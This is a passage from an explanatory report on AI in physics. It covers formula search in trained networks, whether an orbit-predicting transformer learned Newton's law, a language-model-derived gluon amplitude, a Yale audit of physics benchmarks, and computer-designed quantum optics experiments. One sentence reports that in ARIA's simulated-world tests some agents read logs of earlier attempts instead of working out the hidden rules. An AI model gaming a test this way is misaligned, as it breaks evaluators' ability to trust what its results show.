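Yu and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They estimated each grain's mass once from its drag and once from the forces between grains, and the two estimates agreed. They also simulated grains that obeyed the 1/3 rule, and the method recovered the rule, so the deviation in the experiment is probably real. They cannot explain it. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, the most obvious possible cause, should push the power below 1/3, not above it.

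The result on *λ* needs more caution because the formula leaves out the wakes and differs systematically from the learned forces. Some of the apparent dependence on size may come from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. The team seems to have measured new facts about a known kind of system, although Emory University presents the work as a discovery of new physical laws. The trained networks are still the team's most accurate description of the forces, and nobody has yet found a short formula to replace them.

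### Looking for the missing assumption

A formula that fits the data well may not follow from anything physicists already accept. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for an additional assumption that would allow the formula to be derived from accepted axioms. The user supplies the axioms and the formula as polynomial equations.

Kepler's third law shows the idea. For a planet on a circular orbit it says that *ω*²*r*³ = *GM*, where *ω* is the angular speed, *r* the radius of the orbit and *M* the mass of the Sun. Suppose a search has found this formula, and accepted theory gives the force needed to hold a planet of mass *m* on a circle and the strength of gravity:

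*F*꜀ = *mω*²*r* and *r*²*F*₉ = *GMm*, with *F*꜀ the force needed and *F*₉ the gravitational force

These axioms do not imply Kepler's law, because nothing connects the two forces. The method then has three steps:

1. **Encode.** Combine the axioms and the formula, and take all the values of the variables that satisfy them together.
2. **Decompose.** Split this set into its simplest pieces, as *xy* = 0 splits into *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. Here the equations give *r*²*F*꜀ = *mω*²*r*³ = *GMm* = *r*²*F*₉, so either *r* = 0 or *F*꜀ = *F*₉.
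3. **Reason.** Add each candidate to the axioms and test whether the formula now follows.

The useful candidate is *F*_c = *F*_g, meaning that gravity supplies the force that keeps the planet in orbit. Srivastava and colleagues report that their system can explain Kepler's third law and a few other laws when key axioms are missing. The system needs no measurements of the missing relationship, which helps with quantities such as the force between distant bodies.

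Often, any of several assumptions would complete the theory. In one algebraic example, *a* = 0, *z* = *by* and *z* = −*by* would each work, and a physicist would have to choose between them on other grounds. The method is also restricted to polynomials, so as it stands it cannot handle the dust-grain formula, which contains an exponential.

### The orbit model

AI-Noether needs a formula to start from. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict learns a law at all. Developers train a foundation model on a broad prediction task so that people can adapt it to other tasks. The hope is that this training teaches the model how its subject works.

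The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. The model had 109 million adjustable weights and no built-in mechanics. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the model could process positions like words.

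The orbit predictor accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

But Kepler could also predict orbits without a theory of forces. Newton's laws applied to other problems too, so Vafa and colleagues tested the model on new tasks. They retrained it briefly on a few examples and examined how it filled in the rest. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its answers should be consistent with Newton's laws.

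The first test used 100 small datasets in which the right answers depended in a simple way on the true masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

In the second test, the researchers gave the model 1% of the true force vectors for our own solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions for five different samples. The table shows the resulting formulas, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

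| Predictions from | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Orbit model, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Orbit model, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Orbit model, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Orbit model, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Orbit model, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |
| Control that knew the true state, all five samples | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |

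The control was a simple method that averaged the two most similar known cases. With this control, PySR found Newton's law every time, so the formula search itself was working.

The five formulas are unrelated, which suggests that the model's predictions followed no simple rule. Symbolic regression always returns the best formula it finds, even when no short formula fits well. The formulas are therefore not evidence that the model had learned five theories of gravity, and three of them do not even contain the distance.

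A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model that sees only orbits cannot work out the mass. The force depends on that mass, so one could object that the force test was unfair. The experiments partly answer this objection. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' motions. That model's predictions led to the force formula *m*₁e^(−*r*), which is also wrong.

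Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of the test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their predictions were poor, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Newer models are far stronger at physics, so these results are weak evidence about what language models can do now.

A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks learn only what their training task requires. Researchers took a network that could predict legal moves and retrained it to reconstruct the board. It often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had rewarded only legal moves, and it had apparently kept just enough information about the board to predict them.

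### A 2026 reply from Stanford

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. At the start of training, a transformer treats neighbouring bins as unrelated labels, so it has to learn from the data which positions are close together. The model that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read out its internal map of space, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map cannot accurately calculate distances, or an inverse-square force that depends on them.

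Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the raw coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. They measured what each network had learned with linear probes, which test how well a weighted sum of the network's internal values matches a known quantity. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

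| Past positions available | Match with the shape of the ellipse | Match with the gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Kepler would have done. With two, it has to do something closer to Newton's calculation. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

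**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. To predict the third position accurately from only the first two, a network must calculate that pull.

The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one that represented forces less well.

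The reply is limited because all the planets in its experiment orbited stars of the same mass. If the mass varied, as it did in the data of Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to tell how strong the pull was, so the same method would not work unchanged. The two teams also used different kinds of evidence. Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour on new tasks because, they argue, a probe can find a quantity in a network without showing that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues accept that a probe works only if someone already knows what to look for, and they did not extract a formula.

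### Models with no law to extract

The strange equations for the spring in *u* and *v* expressed a simple law, which the right change of variables would recover. The orbit model seems different. Many sets of rules give nearly the same predictions for familiar orbits, and a network may learn a patchwork of rules that each work over a limited range. Better tools for inspecting the network would then reveal that patchwork, not a hidden law for physicists to translate.

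The simulated planets followed Newton's law by design, so a short law existed, but the network predicted their orbits well without learning it. This finding is about the model and doesn't show whether nature contains patterns that no short law can capture.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they can compare a model only with a theory that somebody proposes. Their test could therefore also wrongly fail a model that has a sound but unfamiliar theory. A researcher who tested the Stanford network with the long memory only for forces would likewise have called it a partial failure, even though it had a readable description of orbits.

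In the successful cases, people chose the general form of the answer before the search began. Cranmer, Lemos, Yu and their colleagues all designed networks with a separate part for the influence of one object on another. They therefore knew where to look for a formula and roughly what it would mean, which made it much easier to extract.

Researchers can at least check whether a formula keeps the same form when the data change. The dark-matter search produced the same form after the team withheld the densest halos, and the formula then worked on those halos. The orbit model gave a different formula for every sample, which is a good reason to doubt that any of them described how the model worked.

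## Language models in theoretical physics: new formulas, and the search for new principles

Symbolic regression needs measurements to fit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead start from the equations of an accepted theory and work out their consequences. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proposed a formula in particle physics that a group of physicists had been unable to find, and that another model had proved it. The formula was far shorter than the expressions the physicists had worked out by hand.

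### The amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. Physicists predict how likely a collision of gluons is to have a particular outcome by calculating a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability. The standard method is to draw every way the particles could interact, turn each drawing (a Feynman diagram) into an expression, and add the expressions. "Tree-level" calculations keep only the diagrams without closed loops, but the number of these diagrams still grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons.

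The sum often simplifies to a short formula. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on which way it spins around its direction of motion. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for any number of gluons when exactly two have negative helicity. When only one gluon has negative helicity, the standard argument gives zero at tree level, so physicists had largely ignored that case.

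Each of the *n* gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. An amplitude is a plain number, so every vector in it has to pair with another. Physicists have some freedom in how they write the polarisations, and with the right choice the product of any two polarisations is zero. A term can then be nonzero only if every polarisation pairs with a momentum. But a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, so every term contains a product of two polarisations and is therefore zero.

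*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole in the argument. Physicists split the momentum of a massless particle into two factors and compare particles *i* and *j* with two brackets, ⟨*ij*⟩ for the first factors and [*ij*] for the second. If gluon 1 is the negative one, the "right choice" involves dividing by ⟨1*a*⟩ for every other gluon *a*. When ⟨1*a*⟩ is zero, the division is impossible and the argument fails. The amplitude can then be nonzero if all the ⟨*ij*⟩ are zero. The physicists call this alignment half-collinear because the [*ij*] need not be zero.

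In ordinary spacetime both brackets vanish together, so no accelerator could produce this alignment. It requires complex momenta, or a mathematical version of spacetime with two time dimensions. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the textbook result holds outside this alignment. The nonzero amplitudes may still matter to theorists because they might explain a mismatch in a simplified relative of the gluon theory. Its classical equations have very rich solutions, but its tree diagrams seemed too trivial to reproduce them.

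### From 32 terms to four factors

The surprising claim in the paper's title came from people. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara already suspected that these amplitudes existed, and Guevara had derived a very complicated expression for them. Neither they nor an earlier version of ChatGPT could simplify it.

For four gluons, the hand calculation gives

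*A* = ½(*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄)

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the sign of [*ij*], either +1 or −1, and *A* is the amplitude without some standard factors. Five gluons need 8 terms and six need 32. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions for the case in which a single negative gluon decays into all the others. The six-gluon amplitude became a product of four factors. The model then spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

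The formula is easiest to read with one number *z* for each outgoing gluon, the ratio of the two components of its second momentum factor. If the outgoing gluons are numbered 2 to *n*, the formula amounts to

*A* = ∏ ½[sign(*z*ₘ − *z*ₘ₊₁) + sign(*a*ₘ − *a*)], multiplied over *m* = 2, …, *n* − 1

where *a*ₘ is the average of *z*₂ to *z*ₘ, weighted by energy, and *a* is the average over all the outgoing gluons. Each factor compares two signs. It is +1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, so the whole amplitude can only be +1, −1 or 0.

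For three outgoing gluons of equal energy with *z* = 2, 1, 0, the overall average is 1. The first factor compares 2 − 1 with 2 − 1, and the second compares 1 − 0 with 1.5 − 1. All four differences are positive, so *A* = 1. With *z* = 3, 0, 1, the second factor compares 0 − 1 with 1.5 − 1.33. These differences have opposite signs, so *A* = 0. The hand-derived expression gives the same two answers.

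A reader can also see some consequences without calculating. If *z* decreases from each gluon to the next, every factor is +1, so the amplitude is 1 for any number of gluons. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the machine's formula made this piece of physics more intelligible. The improvement comes partly from narrowing the problem, since the 32-term expression covers every half-collinear arrangement and the short formula covers only the decay. Even so, the short formula would have been hard for anyone to find by looking at the long one.

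A second system, an internal version of GPT-5.2, worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a recursion that builds large amplitudes from smaller pieces by summing over all the ways to cut the ordered list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. For the decay, every group of two or more gluons contributes zero, so only the term with each gluon on its own remains, and that term is the product.

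The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and obeys several rules that any gluon amplitude must follow. One of these, Weinberg's soft theorem, determines how the amplitude behaves as the energy of one gluon approaches zero. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that his team might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

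Nima Arkani-Hamed, an amplitudes specialist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told OpenAI that finding simple formulas had always been fiddly and that he had long suspected computers could do it. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called the result genuinely new but questioned how far the method would generalise. The method has worked on at least one closely related problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, which led in March to *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

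### Calculations that would have taken specialists much longer

By the autumn, models could handle much larger calculations. The physicist Matt von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in amplitudes, such as reaching nine loops in a highly symmetric relative of the gluon theory. *Some HEP-TH News* recounts that staff at Anthropic first asked Claude which problem it could most likely tackle. They then gave it a one-sentence prompt to compute the six-particle amplitude at nine loops, and after that mostly told it to keep going. The calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and Lance Dixon, a specialist in such calculations, validated the answer. Claude seems to have used known methods.

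In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to work on an older problem, how to define the theory of the weak force on a grid instead of in continuous spacetime. Physicists can define the theory of the strong force precisely this way, but the weak force treats left- and right-handed particles differently, and for about fifty years nobody had a generally satisfactory way to put it on a grid. Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case in 1998, and Craig proposed a strategy for extending his method. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a 123-page manuscript in which Craig wrote much of the physics and Astra led the proof. Astra also carried out tests that Craig and his colleagues proposed, including checks in Lean.

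In all these cases a person chose the question, and accepted theory determined what would count as a correct answer.

### The Yale audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concluded that most of the apparent errors behind models' low scores on six widely used physics benchmarks were faults in the tests. Experts re-examined 308 cases and attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

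The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score is an average of four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which is an average of five.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Errors audited | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 56 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 | 0 |
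| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 22 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 98 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 32 | 2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 26 | 5 |

Some of the faults were trivial. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, an equal value. On CritPt, where the Yale team had to derive its own reference answers, the model scored 82.6% before anyone repaired a question. Most of the rise in its score there came from changes to the reference answers and the grading.

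The corrected scores are probably a little too high. For four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed wrong answers that were marked right because the reference answer was also wrong. The before and after scores also cover different sets of questions, but the original scores were still clearly far too low.

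The model's real mistakes often came from not answering the exact question asked. In one problem, it correctly found the values 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, it used a valid argument about a projectile's centre of mass, but applied it to fragments that could land at different times.

Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. John Sous, one of the leaders of the audit, attributes the difference to how well defined the problems are. He says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he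 thinks interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. He says it is not yet clear whether AI can do research from start to finish.

### What a new principle would require

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, make a similar distinction and apply it to discoveries:

- Category A is a new solution or capability, such as AlphaFold's protein predictions.
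- Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. They also place the formulas that language models have found for amplitudes here.
- Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity. They know of no AI discovery in this category.

Shalyt and colleagues see AI repeating the history of physics in reverse. People first used patterns to predict events in the sky, then found laws such as Kepler's, and then found principles that explained the laws. The earlier well-known AI systems searched for explicit equations, while later ones are networks that predict accurately without any. They attribute this shift to what researchers have chosen to reward and do not think it inevitable. The gluon formula is a recent step back toward explicit equations, though it didn't introduce a new principle.

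They believe that AI systems can already come up with unusual ideas, and that the harder task is judging which ideas deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have few examples to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus in a field, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a related argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Models usually learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and the data. Einstein had almost no such gap, because Newton's theory matched nearly every observation. Astronomers had explained the drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing a hidden planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy thinks an AI system would have done the same. He concedes that a language model could probably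 derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

Contradictions between theories can also provide an error signal, without new data. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light, so a program could have detected the conflict without any measurements. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that would adopt temporary axioms, use algebra software to derive their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever it met a contradiction. Programs already do a limited version of this when they search for higher-energy theories that would reduce to a theory known to work at low energies, but people still have to specify the kinds of theory to search.

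### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from before 1911, giving it the observations and consistency requirements of the time, and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The test would be demanding, but it would not cover everything Einstein did. He published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that a freely falling observer feels no gravity. Zahavy treats the 1907 idea as the decisive leap, but a model trained on texts up to 1911 could already have it in its training data. A cutoff before 1907 would test whether a model could make that leap, but would leave less text for training.

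Shalyt and colleagues cite one attempt at such a test, a project called Machina Mirabilis, but treat the question as open. The developers of talkie, a language model trained only on texts from before 1931, have published more about the practical difficulties. According to *Introducing talkie*, the model has 13 billion adjustable weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Relativity and quantum mechanics were both well established by 1931, so talkie cannot show whether a model would discover either, but what its developers learned is still relevant to any later attempt.

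According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the team had to transcribe every text from physical sources. In controlled experiments, a model trained on standard automatic transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple clean-up raised this to 70%. Some later material also got into the training data, for example through new prefaces in reprinted books, and talkie had some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. The team then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during further training, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

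These problems make both success and failure hard to interpret. A model might fail to find relativity only because it was trained on too little text or on bad scans. If it succeeded, someone would have to show that its training data included no textbook from the 1920s.

Testing a language model on invented systems reduces the chance that it is recalling known laws, because no book describes the laws of those systems. In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave a model unfamiliar simulated systems and let it run experiments on them by writing code. The model recovered equations of motion for mechanical systems and worked out the energy functions of some quantum systems from measured averages. These systems still obeyed familiar kinds of physics, so the model did not need a new framework.

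Information can leak in simulated worlds too. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tested models in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

### When accepted physics gets in the way

A modern model has the opposite problem because it has learned the accepted theory thoroughly. A study of simulated universes suggests that such learning can make new physics harder to detect. The study used specialised neural networks, not language models, but it measured this effect, which Zahavy describes only by analogy with Vulcan.

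ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget* (2026) describes work by Veena Krishnaraj of Princeton University and her colleagues. Simulating a universe with unusual physics takes a lot of computing, so the researchers first trained networks on simulations of the standard cosmological model, which take less, and then on a smaller number of simulations with unusual physics. In some cases this cut the number of unusual-physics simulations they needed by more than a factor of ten.

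It worked badly for the mass of neutrinos, very light particles that affect how matter clumps. Changing the neutrino mass looks much like changing *σ*₈, the standard model's measure of how strongly matter clumps. A network that had already learned to attribute certain small-scale patterns to *σ*₈ kept doing so when neutrinos were the cause, which the researchers call negative transfer. The confusion disappeared when they removed the small scales, where the two effects look alike.

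The networks had less trouble with new physics that had distinct effects. So prior knowledge is most likely to mislead a network when a new effect resembles a known one, as Mercury's drift seemed to for decades. Including spare nodes during the first stage of training also helped, because it gave the networks room to learn something new later.

### The dispute over quantum gravity

Physicists disagree most sharply about what AI can do for quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard theorist, is optimistic about AI in fundamental physics. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports a talk in which Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years and said that AI could give physics "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one". He measured intelligence by the number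 of adjustable weights in a model, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recognise a good theory.

Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at the same meeting, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only people ask them. However, both men thought AI might learn to do so within a decade.

The requirements that any theory of quantum gravity must meet give a stronger reason for optimism. Such a theory has to reduce to general relativity at large scales, give finite answers and agree with what physicists believe about black holes. An AI system could generate many candidates and use these requirements to discard most of them quickly. Science 2.0 is sceptical of claims that AI has "solved" quantum gravity, but recommends using it in this way, to check whether proposals are consistent and fit known observations.

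Chandrasekaran did some of this in his November paper with GPT-6 Astra. He calculated a small correction to the entropy of large black holes and got the same coefficient as the physicist Ashoke Sen, who had used a different method. He also argues that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. The match with Sen supports the theory, but Sen's result is also a calculation and had already been published.

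Sceptics answer that quantum gravity is a different kind of problem from the ones AI has solved. For the Yang–Mills proof, mathematicians had already agreed on a statement to prove. Quantum gravity has no such statement, because choosing the axioms is most of the task. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Lean helped to establish the recent mathematical results, but nothing similar is available for Chandrasekaran's theory, so people have to read it and look for weak points. Xataka lists three that the paper acknowledges: the theory leaves out matter, one step rests on a plausible but unproved argument, and it predicts nothing that anyone can measure today.

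A shortage of experiments may be the greater obstacle. Where a machine can control the apparatus, AI systems can already collect their own data. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Claude choose the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and record the results, and The News International reports that the system can do a week's worth of human work in one night. Nobody can do the same for quantum gravity, where string theory and loop quantum gravity have been rivals for decades and no measurement has decided between them.

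Science 2.0 argues that a theory's match with existing observations proves little, because the answer may have been in the model's training data and the model's developers may have tried many theories before publishing one. A stronger demonstration would be a numerical prediction, published with its uncertainty before the data exist, that independent experiments then confirm.

If AI never produces such a theory, the reason might be the laws of nature rather than the AI. Shalyt and colleagues suggest comparing how AI systems perform in different settings. If the systems could find simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old texts, but made no comparable advance in the real world, the remaining laws of nature might be too complicated to find this way, or impossible to test.

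## Experiments designed by computer: entangled photons and gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists can simulate an experiment designed by a computer and, if it looks promising, build it, whereas no measurement can yet test an AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity. In 2014, Mario Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, began working on programs that design experiments. Laboratories have since built some of the designs, though physicists cannot always explain why a design works.

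The programs differ in detail but share a basic procedure:

1. The researchers list the available components, such as lasers, mirrors and crystals, with their physical limits.
2. They describe mathematically what each component does to light, so that a computer can calculate the outcome of any arrangement.
3. They turn the goal into a score.
4. The program searches for the arrangement with the best score.
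5. The program or the researchers remove every part that makes no difference.

Krenn, quoted by stol.it, regards this as one enormous optimisation problem. He says it has little to do with chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text.

### MELVIN

As a student in Vienna, Krenn wanted to produce a complicated kind of entanglement between photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, even when far apart. Neither he nor his colleagues could find an arrangement that worked. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* recounts that he spent a few hours writing a program, left it running overnight and found a solution in the morning.

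The program, MELVIN, shuffled components at random and calculated the result. It stored good arrangements and reused them as parts of larger ones, which made the search more than ten times faster. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes Krenn in a Vienna café in early 2016, looking at a solution that made so little sense that he suspected a bug.

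Krenn had let the program use two crystals, each of which can turn laser light into pairs of photons. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that he expected each crystal to produce one pair, making four photons, and that the result had seemed impossible. It was possible because the photons' paths overlapped. When paths overlap, nothing about a photon reveals which crystal emitted it, and in quantum mechanics, possibilities that nobody can tell apart combine into one state. Krenn and three co-workers published this method in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity".

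MELVIN's designs were also untidy. The program found 51 ways to make a GHZ state, in which three or more particles are entangled together. In 50 of them, one entangled beam went straight to a detector without meeting the other beams. Krenn told Scientific American that he could calculate the solution perfectly but still found it hard to understand intuitively. When asked whether the results were really so counterintuitive or useful, the Geneva physicist Nicolas Gisin said he was not impressed.

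### Experiments as graphs

Overlapping paths led Krenn to think that graph theory could describe these experiments, and his group built Theseus on that idea. In his lectures, Krenn uses a point to represent a photon's path and a line to represent a source of photon pairs. The line's colour represents the photons' mode, such as their polarisation, and its weight represents the amplitude for emitting a pair.

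Take four paths, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each leading to a detector, and four crystals:

| Crystal | Sends a pair along | Mode of both photons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *b* | 0 |
| 2 | *c* and *d* | 0 |
| 3 | *a* and *c* | 1 |
| 4 | *b* and *d* | 1 |

The physicists keep only the runs in which all four detectors fire together. If exactly two pairs are present, they must cover every point once. Crystals 1 and 2 do this, and so do crystals 3 and 4. Any other combination fails because it misses a detector. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, send two photons to *a* and none to *d*. In mathematics, a perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, and this graph has two.

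The amplitude of a matching is the product of its weights. Nobody can tell which two crystals emitted the photons, so the matchings add up to a single state:

*w*₁*w*₂ |0000⟩ + *w*₃*w*₄ |1111⟩

Here |0000⟩ means that all four photons are in mode 0. If the weights are equal, this is a GHZ state. Each photon is equally likely to be found in either mode, but all four are always found in the same mode.

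A program does not know in advance which four lines to draw, so it starts with all of them. There are six pairs of points, and each photon in a pair can be in either mode, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 possible lines. These form 48 perfect matchings, three for each of the 16 possible outcomes. The amplitude for any one outcome is therefore

*A* = *w*(*ab*) *w*(*cd*) + *w*(*ac*) *w*(*bd*) + *w*(*ad*) *w*(*bc*)

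with the weights taken from the lines whose colours match that outcome. The program adjusts the 24 weights until *A* is the same for 0000 and 1111 and zero for the other 14 outcomes. Weights can be negative, so unwanted terms can cancel. Then it removes a line, readjusts the rest, and keeps the change if the graph still gives the right state. At best, it gets down to four lines.

Changing the weights smoothly is much easier for a computer than rearranging parts. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020), the paper on Theseus, notes that earlier work had needed tens of thousands of hours of processor time to find a useful design. The paper also presents Theseus as probably the first algorithm to give scientists new concepts in a targeted and systematic way.

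The small graph shows what this strong claim could mean. Four points can be joined in pairs in three ways, and the graph uses only two of them. Adding the third, *ad* and *bc*, in a new colour gives a GHZ state with three levels instead of two. A fourth colour would have to reuse one of the pairings. Its lines would then combine with lines of another colour and produce mixed outcomes, which further lines would have to cancel. A reader can see all this without calculating anything, as de Regt and Dieks's criterion requires.

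### A design that looked wrong

In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. The method starts with two entangled pairs, *A* with *B* and *C* with *D*. Measuring *B* and *C* together in a particular way leaves *A* and *D* entangled. Physicists call this entanglement swapping, and quantum technology now relies on it.

Krenn's student Sören Arlt looked for the best way to do this with PyTheus, the open-source successor to Theseus. Its design looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The program had used a technique from another area, multiphoton interference, and its design was simpler than the original. Krenn's group confirmed by a separate mathematical analysis that it should work. In December 2024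 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked.

The four-crystal graph shows how this is possible. No crystal sends a pair of photons along *a* and *d*. But if the physicists measure the photons in *b* and *c* without revealing their modes, and both measurements give the right result, the photons in *a* and *d* are left in the entangled state |00⟩ + |11⟩.

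*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) collected a hundred such designs. Each solved a single problem, so a person still had to find the pattern connecting them. In 2026 Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a language model to write short programs that generate a design for every size of a problem. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* presents this as a way for researchers to understand AI results faster. Gragera Garcés reports in *Meta-design* (2026) that some of the resulting constructions were previously unknown.

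The GHZ example shows why a program can be easier to understand than a list of designs. The four lines form a ring, *a*–*b*–*d*–*c*–*a*, whose colours alternate. Any ring with an even number of points and alternating colours has exactly two perfect matchings, one of each colour. So a few lines of code that draw such a ring describe how to make a two-level GHZ state with 4, 6 or 100 photons. Someone who had only the separate designs would have to find the ring pattern themselves.

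### A search for better gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the returning beams. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had helped to optimise LIGO. After its first detection in 2015, he wanted to know whether a different layout could do better.

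In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari estimate that even ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts. Every part also has adjustable properties, such as how much light it transmits, so no program could try the layouts one by one.

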